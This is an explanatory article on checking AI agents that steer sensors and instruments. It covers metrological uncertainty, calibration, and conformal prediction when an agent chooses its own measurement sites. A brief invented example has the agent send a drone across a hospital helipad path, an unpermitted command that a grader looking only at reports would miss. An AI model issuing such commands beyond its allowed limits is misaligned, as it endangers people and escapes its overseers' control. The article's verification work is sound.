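# Verifying AI agents that control sensors and scientific instruments: what uncertainty estimates can and cannot guarantee

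## What a sensing agent does and what can be checked

A sensing agent is an AI system that chooses measurements, commands the equipment that makes them, and interprets the readings. The equipment can be a drone, a road vehicle, a microscope or a spectrometer. Automated laboratories are older than today's language models, but a general-purpose model can now choose the measurements and interpret the readings. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer that lets agents find and operate laboratory and factory devices. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents that act outside a chat window, Zhu and Cai (2026) list microscopes, liquid handlers and laser alignment among the standard's demonstrations. They also point out that connecting a device to an agent does not establish that the sensing is calibrated.

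People who rely on a sensing agent need to know whether it behaved as intended and how far they can trust its stated uncertainty. Users of ordinary instruments have similar questions, but the answers are harder to find when a program decides where to point the instrument.

### One measuring cycle

Suppose a town wants to know where the air around a school is worst. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The traditional tool is a fixed recorder, a box on a lamp post that logs nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, once a minute. An engineer chose the lamp post before any data came in, and the box stays there whatever it records. If its sensor works, the log is a fair record of the air at that post only.

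Now the town uses a drone run by a sensing agent. An officer sets the goal of finding the worst air within 500 meters of the school before 9 a.m. The agent chooses a junction on the main road and commands the drone to hover there for two minutes at a height of 10 meters. The gas sensor returns a reading of 58 micrograms per cubic meter. A reading is the value an instrument gives before anyone interprets it. The agent then makes an interpretation, a claim about the world, that queueing traffic has pushed pollution above the town's alert level of 50. It files a report with a margin of error and picks the next site.

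The agent chooses the drone's next site based on the last reading. If the reading at the junction had been 30, the agent would have sent the drone somewhere else. The finished data set therefore reflects the agent's decisions as well as the pollution. If the agent keeps returning to places with high readings, the average of its readings will overstate the neighborhood's average, even with a perfect sensor.

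*When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six stages, from observation to feedback, and treats sensing as a deliberate action that reduces uncertainty. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026), a survey of robots and other agents with bodies, uses four stages: perception, planning, execution and reflection. Li and colleagues describe two details that matter for checking. First, sensor readings need interpretation. A radar echo gives an object's distance and speed, but an agent cannot tell from those numbers whether the object is a vehicle or whether it is behaving oddly. Second, a large reasoning model is too slow to steer hardware moment by moment, so it sets priorities while simpler controllers do the fast work. When the drone ends up in the wrong place, the fault may lie with the model or the controllers.

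### Six things to check

Six separate things about the cycle are open to checking, and each can fail while the other five pass.

A correct report doesn't show that the agent's commands were permitted or safe. Suppose the drone crosses the approach path of a hospital helipad on its way to the junction, and no helicopter comes. The drone samples the right place, the reading is accurate and the report is correct. Someone grading the flight only by its report would find no fault, but the agent should never have sent the command. Software between the agent and the drone could have refused it.

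The drone may also fail to carry out a correct command. Satellite signals bounce off tall buildings, so the drone hovers in a side street 60 meters from the junction while its log records the junction as its position. The sensor measures the side street's air correctly, but the town attributes the reading to the junction.

A badly chosen site is harder to spot. After one high reading, the agent returns to the main road nine times and never visits the canal side of the school, where a builder is running diesel generators. Every number is right, and so is every claim about the places the drone visited, but the agent has not found the worst air near the school, which is what the town asked for. Zhu and Cai describe the same problem in laboratories, where a system can follow the protocol, obtain a valid measurement and reason consistently from it, but still investigate the wrong question.

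The reading may be wrong. If damp gets into the drone's gas sensor and adds 20 micrograms, the drone returns 58 when the true value is 38. Damp is a hidden state here, a physical condition that affects the readings but is not reported by the instrument. Zhu and Cai list wear and contamination among the hidden states of robots and laboratories. In these settings, they look for evidence of success from independent sensors, calibrated measurement and physical inspection, since a faulty sensor can keep producing plausible numbers.

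An agent can misinterpret readings even when the sensor is dry and accurate. For example, it might find high pollution readings beside a bus depot and report the depot as the source, when the wind had been carrying the pollution there from the ring road all morning.

The last thing to check is the agent's stated confidence. The agent gives each estimate an error band, an interval that it says will contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The estimates themselves are as good as the sensor allows. The town then takes reference measurements at 200 of the same spots at the same moments. These are independent measurements that it trusts enough to judge the agent by. Only 120 of the bands contain the reference value, so coverage, the share of bands that contain the true value, is 60 percent. No single report could have revealed this, because a sound 90 percent band also misses one time in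 ten.

Tests of AI agents tend to skip most of this list. In the evaluations Zhu and Cai examined, the tests measured only whether the model selected a plausible action and whether the final state met a benchmark's criterion. They call outcome verification the "missing middle" and describe a chain of conditions between these two endpoints. The system must understand the request, and the person making it must have the authority to do so. Current conditions must permit each action, and the environment must execute it as assumed. Someone or something must then observe the final state and its side effects, and any failure must trigger containment or recovery. A fluent explanation from the agent doesn't verify any of these conditions. Using the same model as a judge doesn't help much either, because whatever caused an error in its actions is likely to cause one in its judgment.

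Zhu and Cai base this on representative studies and do not present it as a measured rate. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a neighboring field, radio networks that double as radar. They checked studies against nine criteria suited to agents, including goal completion and recovery time, and no study reported more than one or two. They graded most systems in that literature as not yet full agents, so the count is better evidence that researchers have measured little than that agents perform badly.

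A sensing agent's measurements are harder to check than a coding agent's files, which others can test later. Nobody can repeat the drone's 8:10 measurement at noon, because the air it measured has blown away. Unless someone also takes a reference measurement at 8:10, the town must rely on an argument about how far to trust the instrument.

### What metrologists mean by uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for such arguments. They appear in *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), known as the GUM, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organizations. The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter, attached to a result, that characterizes the spread of values that "could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity to be measured. Uncertainty differs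 from error, which is the gap between the result and the true value and cannot be known exactly. A result with a large uncertainty may still have a very small error.

Metrologists traditionally divide measurement error into random and systematic parts. Random error varies unpredictably between readings and usually shrinks when more readings are averaged, while systematic error does not average away. When metrologists recognize the cause of a systematic error, they correct for it and include any remaining doubt about the correction in the uncertainty. The GUM warns against the phrase "systematic uncertainty" because a component that is random in one measurement can be systematic in another. For example, random noise when the town calibrates its sensor becomes a fixed offset on every later flight. The guide instead classifies uncertainties by how people evaluate them. Type A evaluations use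 statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B evaluations use other means, such as a manufacturer's specification.

An example from the guide shows how the two combine. A digital voltmeter gives an average of 0.928571 volts over repeated readings, and their scatter puts the standard uncertainty of that average (its standard deviation) at 12 microvolts. The maker's specification allows a further error of up to 15 microvolts either way. With no reason to favor any value in that range, the guide treats all of them as equally likely, and the standard deviation of such a flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, or 8.7 microvolts. For independent components that simply add, the squares of the uncertainties add:

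√(12² + 8.7²) ≈ 15 microvolts

The total is well below the sum of 20.7 microvolts because independent errors partly cancel. Metrologists multiply this total by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get an interval. A factor of 2 gives ±30 microvolts, which should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time if the distribution is roughly normal and is based on enough data.

Adding the squares of uncertainties gives the wrong result when the errors are shared. The GUM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against one standard whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. Treating the ten as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the chain. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction.

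The drone has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 6 micrograms and share one calibration with an uncertainty of 4 micrograms. One reading then has a combined uncertainty of 7.2 micrograms. Averaging nine readings of steady air cuts the random part to 2 and the total to 4.5. Averaging 900 cuts the total to 4.0, and more readings would barely lower it. An agent programmed to treat all 900 readings as independent would report an uncertainty of 0.24 micrograms, about seventeen times too small.

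This calculation leaves out some of the failures around the school. An effect that nobody has recognized, such as the damp, adds to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty. The JCGM guide's measures of uncertainty are also not intended to cover mistakes in recording or analyzing data, so they may not account for the misplaced hover. The guide does list unrepresentative sampling as a source of uncertainty, but someone has to notice that the canal side was not visited and estimate how much uncertainty this adds. The guide states that the quality of a stated uncertainty depends on the understanding and integrity of the people who assign it, but with a sensing agent, some of that judgment is left to the software being tested.

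### Two kinds of calibration

The word "calibration" has one meaning in metrology and another in machine learning. Instrument calibration compares an instrument with a known standard to correct its readings and state their uncertainty. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines it as first establishing how the instrument's indications relate to the standard's known values, then using that relation to turn later indications into results. Adjusting the instrument is a separate operation. Confidence calibration, the machine learning sense, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. If an agent reports 100 sources, each at 70 percent confidence, about 70 should prove to be sources.

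The drone can have a calibrated sensor without reliable confidence levels, or the reverse. With a freshly calibrated sensor, the agent may still attach 95 percent confidence to guesses about bus depots that are right half the time. With a poor sensor, it may report bands of ±25 micrograms that contain the true value as often as it claims but may be too wide to be useful. The JCGM vocabulary notes that an unbroken chain of calibrations back to a standard does not rule out mistakes, so a calibration certificate does not guarantee that the sensor's readings are correct.

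The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to redefine measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a value after measuring it. About two-thirds of roughly 450 respondents at a 2025 webinar favored the change, though half also wanted more justification. The committee's two working groups could not agree, and the draft vocabulary that members will vote on keeps the old definition. The group responsible for the GUM also held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need shared terms.

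### Verification, validation and certification

A writer in Quality Magazine complains that industry uses calibration, verification, validation and certification interchangeably. The JCGM vocabulary defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item fulfills specified requirements. Validation is verification in which those requirements are adequate for an intended use. The vocabulary gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which needs to be validated again before anyone uses it on human blood serum. In certification, an authorized body attests that an item meets named requirements.

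If the town's specification calls for a gas sensor accurate to 5 micrograms in a test chamber, a laboratory can verify that in an afternoon. Validation tests whether the sensor can find the most polluted street near a school when it is mounted under a drone's rotors in damp air. An aviation authority may certify the drone to fly over the town, but that certification doesn't cover the accuracy of the pollution map.

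### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence is enough for all six checks. Software that stops the drone short of the helipad cannot detect a damp sensor, and a theorem about coverage holds only under assumptions that the agent's choice of sites can violate.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theorems | If the assumptions hold, how often will error bands contain the true value, or actions stay within a limit? |
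| Audit statistics from random re-measurement | How often was this agent wrong over a given period, at sites it chose itself? |
| Engineering checks on commands | Can a forbidden command reach the equipment? |
| Controlled tests | How often does the agent succeed at tasks whose answers the testers know? |
| Case reports | What kinds of failure have happened at least once? |
| Field deployments | Does the system keep working amid weather, wear and other people? |
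| Demands of certifiers and users | How much evidence is enough for a particular use? |

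## Error bands when the agent chooses where to measure

Conformal prediction, pioneered by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, builds error bands that provably reach their stated coverage on average, whatever model produced the estimates. The proof assumes that new cases statistically resemble past ones, and an agent that picks its own measurement sites tends to break that condition. Statisticians have adapted the method to some kinds of site selection, but the adaptations require knowledge about the agent that its users may not have.

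### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version to run is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, set it out in four steps:

1. Fit a model to one part of the past data.
2. Apply the model to the calibration set, a separate group of past cases with known true values, and record how far each estimate was from the truth.
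3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, pick the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, report the model's estimate plus or minus that error.

Suppose the town with the air-quality drone has 19 calibration cases, each a site where it also took a reference measurement. For a 90 percent band, the town takes the 18th smallest error, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 7 micrograms and the drone estimates 58 at a new junction, the band runs from 51 to 65.

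The proof uses the ranks of the errors. After the drone visits the junction there are 20 errors, and the town knows all but the last, which it could learn only by taking another reference measurement. Ties aside, the band contains the true value exactly when the unknown error is among the 18 smallest of the 20. If that error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, the chance of this is 18/20, or 90 percent.

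"Equally likely" assumes exchangeability, meaning that past and new cases could be put in any order without changing their joint probability. If someone shuffled the 20 cases and removed the dates, an inspector could not tell which was new. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, and so are some kinds of dependent data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of this proof and also shows that, if no errors tie, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

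The argument holds however good or bad the model is. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its bands are wide, but they still contain the truth nine times in ten. The size of the calibration set does matter. A 99 percent band from 19 cases would need the 20th smallest of 19 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinitely wide band.

### What the 90 percent is an average over

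The guarantee is an average over two things. One is the luck of the calibration set. If many towns each drew their own 19 cases and built a band, the bands would cover 90 percent of new cases on average across the towns, but some towns would do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact spread for independent cases from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number and no errors tie, the long-run coverage of one town's band follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

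coverage ~ Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1))

With 19 cases, true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, and about one town in twelve would have a band with true coverage below 80 percent. With 100 cases, the mean is about 0.90 and the standard deviation about 0.03, so a true coverage of 87 or 93 percent would not be unusual. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes about 900 cases. A town that wants protection against an unlucky set of cases can aim slightly above 90 percent, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose the higher target so that true coverage has only a small, chosen probability of falling below 90 percent.

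The guarantee is also an average over the new cases. A band can reach 90 percent coverage overall by covering nearly every easy case and missing many of the hard ones. This matters little when the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same, but a sensing agent can change that mix by choosing where to measure.

### Calm sites and plumes

Suppose the town calibrates at sites that represent the neighborhood as a whole. (These numbers are invented too.) Nine in ten are calm sites, where the estimate is within 2 units of the truth 95 percent of the time. The other tenth lie in plumes, streaks of dirty air behind a generator or a line of traffic. Concentrations there change within a few meters, and the estimate is within 2 units only half the time. A band of plus or minus 2 units therefore covers

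0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905

or 90.5 percent of cases, which is just what the town wanted.

The town then sends out the agent to find the worst air. It does its job well and spends 80 percent of its time in plumes. Coverage falls to

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59

The sensor and the model are working properly, and the errors at each kind of site are the same as before. If the town checked the band against more sites from the original survey, it would again find about 90 percent coverage. To discover the problem, it would have to take reference measurements where the agent goes.

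### Why nobody can promise 90 percent at every site

No method can guarantee 90 percent coverage at each individual site without further assumptions. Such a guarantee would make the mix of sites irrelevant, at least for an agent that chose them without using the calibration data. Vovk published an early impossibility result in 2012, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues extended it in 2021. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a version for sites that vary continuously, so that the exact same site never comes up twice.

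Their argument, roughly, starts by supposing that a method guarantees 90 percent coverage at every site, for every possible pattern of pollution. They pick any spot, such as the school gate, and any value, such as 500 micrograms. They then imagine a second world that matches the real one except that one draw in 100,000 lands exactly on the gate and has a true value of exactly 500. The guarantee applies there too, so the band at the gate must contain 500 at least 90 percent of the time. But a calibration set of 100 cases has at most a 0.1 percent chance of including the odd draw. The data from the two worlds therefore look almost identical, and the band at the real gate must also contain 500 at least 89.9 percent of the time. As the odd draw is made rarer, that minimum rises to 90 percent.

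The same argument works for 5,000 micrograms, or any other number, so at any given site the band must be infinitely wide at least 90 percent of the time. The theorem applies to every continuous distribution of sites, even when pollution varies smoothly, so no method can give narrow bands in the smooth cases and wide ones in the rest.

The town can get coverage for broad groups of sites by sorting its calibration cases into calm and plume and running the four steps separately in each group. With 90 calm cases it takes the 82nd smallest calm error, and with ten plume cases it takes the largest plume error. Each group then has its own 90 percent guarantee, however the agent divides its time between them. The 90 percent band is infinite for any group with fewer than nine calibration cases.

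The guarantee for group bands holds only if the town defines the groups without looking at the calibration errors and can tell which group a new site belongs to without knowing the true value there. Even then, the guarantee is an average within each group. If the agent heads for the dense core of each plume and the calibration cases came mostly from the edges, coverage in the plume group can fall below 90 percent.

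### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues instead kept one calibration set and counted some cases more than others. They assumed covariate shift, where the mix of sites changes but the relation between a site and its true value stays the same. The weight for each calibration case is how often its kind of site comes up now divided by how often it came up during calibration. For the drone, the weights are 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for calm sites and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for plumes. To find the band's half-width, the method adds up the weights in order of increasing error and takes the error at which the sum reaches 90 percent of the total. The total includes the new case's weight, and the method treats that case's unknown error as infinite.

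This brings average coverage back to at least 90 percent, but the result then depends on very few cases. At a new plume site the total weight is 90 × 0.22 + 10 × 8 + 8 = 108. The new case holds 8/108, or 7.4 percent, as does each plume case in the calibration set. The band may leave out 10 percent of the weight. The new case accounts for 7.4 of those 10 percentage points, and the remaining 2.6 are too few to leave out even one plume case, so the half-width can't be less than the largest of the ten plume errors. If the town's 100 cases had included six or fewer plume cases, the new case would hold more than 10 percent of the weight and the band would be infinite. This would happen with about 12 percent of calibration sets.

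A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(90 × 0.22 + 10 × 8)² / (90 × 0.22² + 10 × 8²) ≈ 15.5

The town took 100 reference measurements, but for this agent they are worth about 15.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from airfoils (wing sections), each with five features such as air speed and angle of attack. They fitted a model on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and tested on the remaining half. To create a shift, they drew a second test set from that half so that some feature values came up far more often than others. They repeated this 5,000 times with a target of 90 percent.

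| Test data | Band | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from trial to trial with the weighted bands. When the researchers ran the ordinary method on data without any shift, using a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size, the spread was almost the same, so the loss of effective data explains the extra variation. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses the same issue in theory, with bounds on reliability that depend on the severity of the shift and the size of the data set.

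To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from shifted ones using only the features, then weighted each case by the odds the classifier assigned to it. This worked well with five features and a shift they had designed, but estimating the weights is much harder with many features. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses that correct coverage requires the covariate shift assumption to hold and the weights to be known or well approximated. Calibration must also have had some chance of including every kind of site the agent might visit. If the town never calibrated in a plume, weighting cannot correct the error bands there.

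### When the calibration data influence the choice

Reweighting assumes that the agent's new mix of sites was fixed in advance. But an agent often chooses sites using the same data that the town uses for calibration. One unusually high value by the bus depot can lead the agent to send the drone back there all morning. The new case then depends on the calibration cases, so the proof for covariate shift no longer applies.

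When an agent uses earlier data to choose where to measure, its choices change the kind of cases it meets. This is called feedback shift. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines the one-step form. Past cases come from one fixed distribution, and the agent uses them to choose a new distribution of sites, from which it draws its next site. The relation between a site and its true value stays the same. The paper's main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a better protein.

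Fannjiang and colleagues weight each calibration case by imagining that it had swapped places with the new one. Suppose the depot had been the new case and the junction had been in the past data. The depot's weight is the probability that the agent would then have chosen the depot, divided by how often such a site came up in the original data. This calculation needs the true value at the junction, which is unknown, so the method repeats it for a grid of candidate values and keeps each candidate that fits. The researchers proved that the resulting bands have at least the target coverage.

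The swaps can take a lot of computation because each one may require retraining the agent's model. In their protein experiments, the researchers used sets of 96 to 384 measured sequences and tried 111 candidate values. With 96 sequences, computing one band directly would require training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For two common types of model, they found algebra that reduces this number to 97.

Anyone applying the method also needs to know the agent's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to pick its next action. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that protein designers do know it, because they wrote the procedure. If they can't write down its probabilities, they can estimate them by running it many times. A drone that draws its next site from an explicit list of probabilities would be equally easy to handle. A language model that reads a map, reasons for a page and then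 names a junction is harder to handle. The town could rerun the model many times and count its answers, but it would have to repeat this for every swapped version of the data, and a change of model version would make the counts out of date.

Splitting the data can avoid most of this work. If the town keeps its calibration cases hidden from the agent, the new site is independent of them, and the problem is ordinary covariate shift again. The same reasoning covers later choices, as long as the hidden cases influence none of them. The town still needs to know how often the agent would choose each kind of site, but only given the data the agent had. Over time, as the agent concentrates on places the original survey rarely visited, a few hidden cases get most of the weight and the bands widen. To counter this, the town would have to add some of the agent's new sites to the calibration set, which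 reintroduces the feedback.

### Feedback over many steps

In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) considered agents that choose repeatedly, with each choice depending on all the earlier data. They started from a more general result, that valid bands exist whenever the joint distribution of past and new cases has a well-defined probability density. The theory does not require exchangeability, which only makes the bands easier to calculate.

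The argument again begins with shuffled cases. Suppose someone knows the values of all n + 1 cases but not the order in which they arrived. The probability that a particular case came last is the total probability of all the orderings that end with it, divided by the total probability of all the orderings:

weight of case i = (sum of f over orderings that end with i) / (sum of f over all orderings)

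Here f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence. These weights replace the ones Tibshirani and colleagues used, and the rest of the method is unchanged. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering is equally probable, so each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the result is ordinary conformal prediction.

This theorem is hard to turn into a usable band for two reasons. The number of orderings is (n + 1) factorial, which is about 2.4 quintillion for just 19 calibration cases. The theorem also requires knowing f, whereas conformal prediction is attractive because it normally doesn't require knowing the distribution of the data.

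Both obstacles are smaller when the agent selects its own sites. The density f factors into the probability that the agent chose each site, given what it had seen so far, and the probability of each true value given its site. If the relation between sites and true values never changes, the true-value factors have the same product in every ordering, so they cancel out of the weights. Only the agent's choice probabilities remain, so anyone who knows the policy can calculate the weights without knowing how pollution behaves.

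For 16 calibration cases and ten choices by the agent, the number of terms is still on the order of 17 × 18 × ... × 26, or 19 trillion. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the weights by using only the agent's most recent choices. Using the last three of the ten reduces the count to 15,600. In their timings, the calculation took about 1.6 milliseconds with three choices and 14 seconds with six, and each additional choice multiplied the time by more than ten. The exact guarantee does not hold for the approximation, so the evidence for it is experimental.

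The longest of these experiments simulated active learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses the measurement likely to improve its model most. The researchers used four public data sets on airfoil noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments, each with between 1,503 and 60,021 cases. Each run started with 64 training cases and 16 calibration cases. The agent then chose 70 more, favoring those where its model was most uncertain, and a coin flip assigned each one to the training set or the calibration set. The error bands were meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, and the researchers averaged the results over 350 runs.

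With weights based on the last three choices, coverage stayed at or above the target on all four data sets through all 70 steps. Coverage fell below the target with three competing methods, which were ordinary split conformal prediction, the one-step correction, and adaptive conformal inference, which widens or narrows later bands in response to recent misses. The new method's bands also narrowed in later steps, as more data came in.

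In separate protein design experiments, the agent looked for the brightest fluorescent protein instead of the most informative one, a goal closer to the drone's search for the worst air. Using the last three or four choices kept coverage on target over ten steps, while the simpler methods fell short. But some of the bands were infinitely wide because, as in the town with too few plume cases, the agent chose a case so unlike its calibration data that the new case held more than 10 percent of the weight.

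Prinster and colleagues also tried restricting the agent. They capped its preference for unusual cases so that the new case's weight, calculated from the latest choice alone, always stayed below 10 percent. The cap loosened as calibration data accumulated. In the active learning experiments, this removed every infinite band without loss of coverage, though in some of them the model improved more slowly at first. They write that "to control is to change, but statistics requires consistency." An agent that can measure anywhere from the start will reach places where a valid band has to be infinite.

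These experiments are good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold, and the researchers designed them so that the assumptions would hold. They wrote the agent's policy, so they knew the probability of every choice. They took the true values from existing data sets and added random noise, so the relation between cases and values could not change midway. The coverage figures are averages over hundreds of repetitions of the whole campaign, but a town surveys its air only once. If an early reading sends the drone to an unusually difficult part of the neighborhood, many of that morning's bands may miss the true values at once.

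More recent work on feedback also relies on known probabilities. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, predict an upper limit on how many interactions an AI agent will need to finish a task. Running every task long enough to check the limit would cost too much, so their method selects tasks to follow at random, using probabilities that it sets and records. A task that exceeds the limit counts as four misses if it had a one-in-four chance of being seen to do so. They proved a guarantee for coverage averaged over a series of tasks, and tested the method on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following. None of these involves a sensor, but using the method with one would also require knowing how likely each observation was.

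### When the sensor drifts

All the corrections for an agent's choices assume that the errors at a given kind of site stay as they were during calibration. Sensor drift, a gradual change in how an instrument responds, breaks this assumption, so the bands can fail even if the agent visits exactly the same mix of sites as the original survey. Suppose damp slowly adds 2 units to every reading. If the errors at calm sites used to fall evenly above and below zero, coverage of the 2-unit band there drops from 95 percent to about 50, because every error that was above zero is now larger than 2 units.

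Reweighting by site can't detect or correct this, because the town calculates the weights of 0.22 and 8 from how often the agent visits each kind of site, which damp doesn't change. The weighted band would still use errors from a dry sensor and would look as trustworthy as before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighted bands can, in principle, remain valid under drift, when the relation between sites and true values changes, provided the weights reflect the change in both together. But calculating those weights requires knowing how the drift altered the relation, and someone who knew that could correct the readings. Prinster and colleagues' general theorem has the same difficulty. With a drifting sensor, the factors for the true values differ from one ordering to another, so they no longer cancel, and knowing the agent's policy isn't enough.

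Barber and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the right weights. The user fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more influence, and the theory limits how far coverage can fall below the target. This limit is reassuring only if the cases with the most weight still resemble the new one. For the drone, those cases would have to be reference measurements the town took after the damp got in.

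## Guarantees about actions instead of readings

A sensing agent also uses error bands to decide what to do, such as whether the wind at a junction is calm enough for the drone to hover there, but a valid band does not guarantee that the decision is safe.

Suppose the agent is considering 20 sites and, for each, has an upper limit on gust speed that holds 95 percent of the time. Gusts at all 20 sites are slightly stronger than the drone can withstand, so any limit that falls below the true gust speed makes its site look safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one site looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The agent sends the drone to a site that looks safe if there is one, so the drone flies into dangerous wind 64 percent of the time, even though each limit is as reliable as stated.

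The coverage proof assumes that the agent picks a site without looking at that site's band. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for policies. The weighted bands for feedback shift are valid for actions drawn from any fixed policy. But using the bands to select a policy favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate, and the coverage proof doesn't account for that.

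### Adjusting the band after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up the assumption that new cases resemble past ones. Their method keeps a working miss rate, α_t, which sets the width of the band at step t. Once the true value is known, the method updates the rate:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate the user wants, err_t is 1 if the band missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a 10 percent target and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which widens the next band. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

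If the working rate falls below 0, the band becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the band is empty and must miss. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. This limits the sum of all the adjustments, and dividing by the number of steps T gives a bound on the share of misses:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With 1,000 steps, a step size of 0.05 and a starting working rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the share of misses must be between 8.1 and 11.9 percent. This holds for any sequence of data, including one that the agent's own choices have shifted.

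The bound limits the average miss rate, but not when the misses happen. A run of 900 hits followed by 100 straight misses also has a 10 percent miss rate, and the algorithm can produce it at a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. Suppose the drone spends 900 steps over a park where its errors are unusually small. Each hit raises the working rate by 0.0005, so it climbs from 0.10 to 0.55 and the bands shrink. The drone then enters a plume, where the errors are much larger. Each miss lowers the rate by only 0.0045, so it takes 100 misses to return to 0.10, and the band stays finite throughout.

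At a step size of 0.05, the band would become infinite after at most about 23 misses in a row. A larger step size shortens these runs but makes the bands swing between very narrow and very wide. A smaller step size allows longer runs and weakens the long-run bound on the share of misses. At 0.005, the bound allows that share to differ from the target by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 time steps.

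Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, coverage varied around 90 percent about as much as it would by chance alone. A version that kept the working rate fixed clearly failed for four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae, whose volatility it did not cover during the 2008 financial crisis.

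They also proved a bound for shorter periods, but it relies on assumptions, such as a known amount of shift, that *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes as unrealistic. That paper removes these assumptions and bounds how far the working rate is from the ideal rate over shorter periods. The original update is still used, for example in *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety analysis with learned models of the environment.

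Stock prices suit this method because the true value is known the next day. The town would need a reference measurement after every drone reading, which would make the drone largely unnecessary. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* that the need for prompt feedback is a real restriction. A walking robot can get this feedback because stepping on the terrain shows whether its forecast was right.

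Adaptive methods also get feedback too late to prevent the first misses. In *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that when a change of policy causes an abrupt shift, this delay compromises safety at that moment, even if the long-run average recovers.

### Adjusting the agent's caution

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, skip the band and apply a similar update to the decisions themselves. They give the agent a single control variable, λ, with higher values meaning bolder actions. After each action the agent observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1, and the variable changes by a step size η times the gap between the tolerated loss ε and the actual one:

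λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t)

A loss above the tolerance ε makes the next action more cautious. The average loss after t steps is at most ε plus a term proportional to 1/t. An agent can be less cautious under this scheme than with error bands, because it doesn't have to allow for uncertainty that doesn't affect its decisions.

The proof requires some setting of λ that is cautious enough to keep the average loss within the tolerance over a fixed number of steps, whatever happens. For error bands such a setting always exists, since an infinitely wide band never misses. For a drone, an engineer has to show that one exists, because in a strong gust there may be no command that keeps the drone from hitting a wall.

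Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a plaza among pedestrians whose movements came from real recordings. At every step size they tried, the robot reached its goal faster than one using adaptive conformal inference. It avoided collisions when the step size was large enough but hit people when it was near zero. The theorem allows this because the extra term in its bound grows as the step size shrinks.

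Huang and colleagues used a highway simulation to try a simpler rule, which switches a car to a cautious policy when a forecast of danger plus its error margin exceeds a threshold. They trained the policies at speeds of 20 to 30 meters per second and then allowed speeds up to 40. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds.

| Policy | Average duration | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s |
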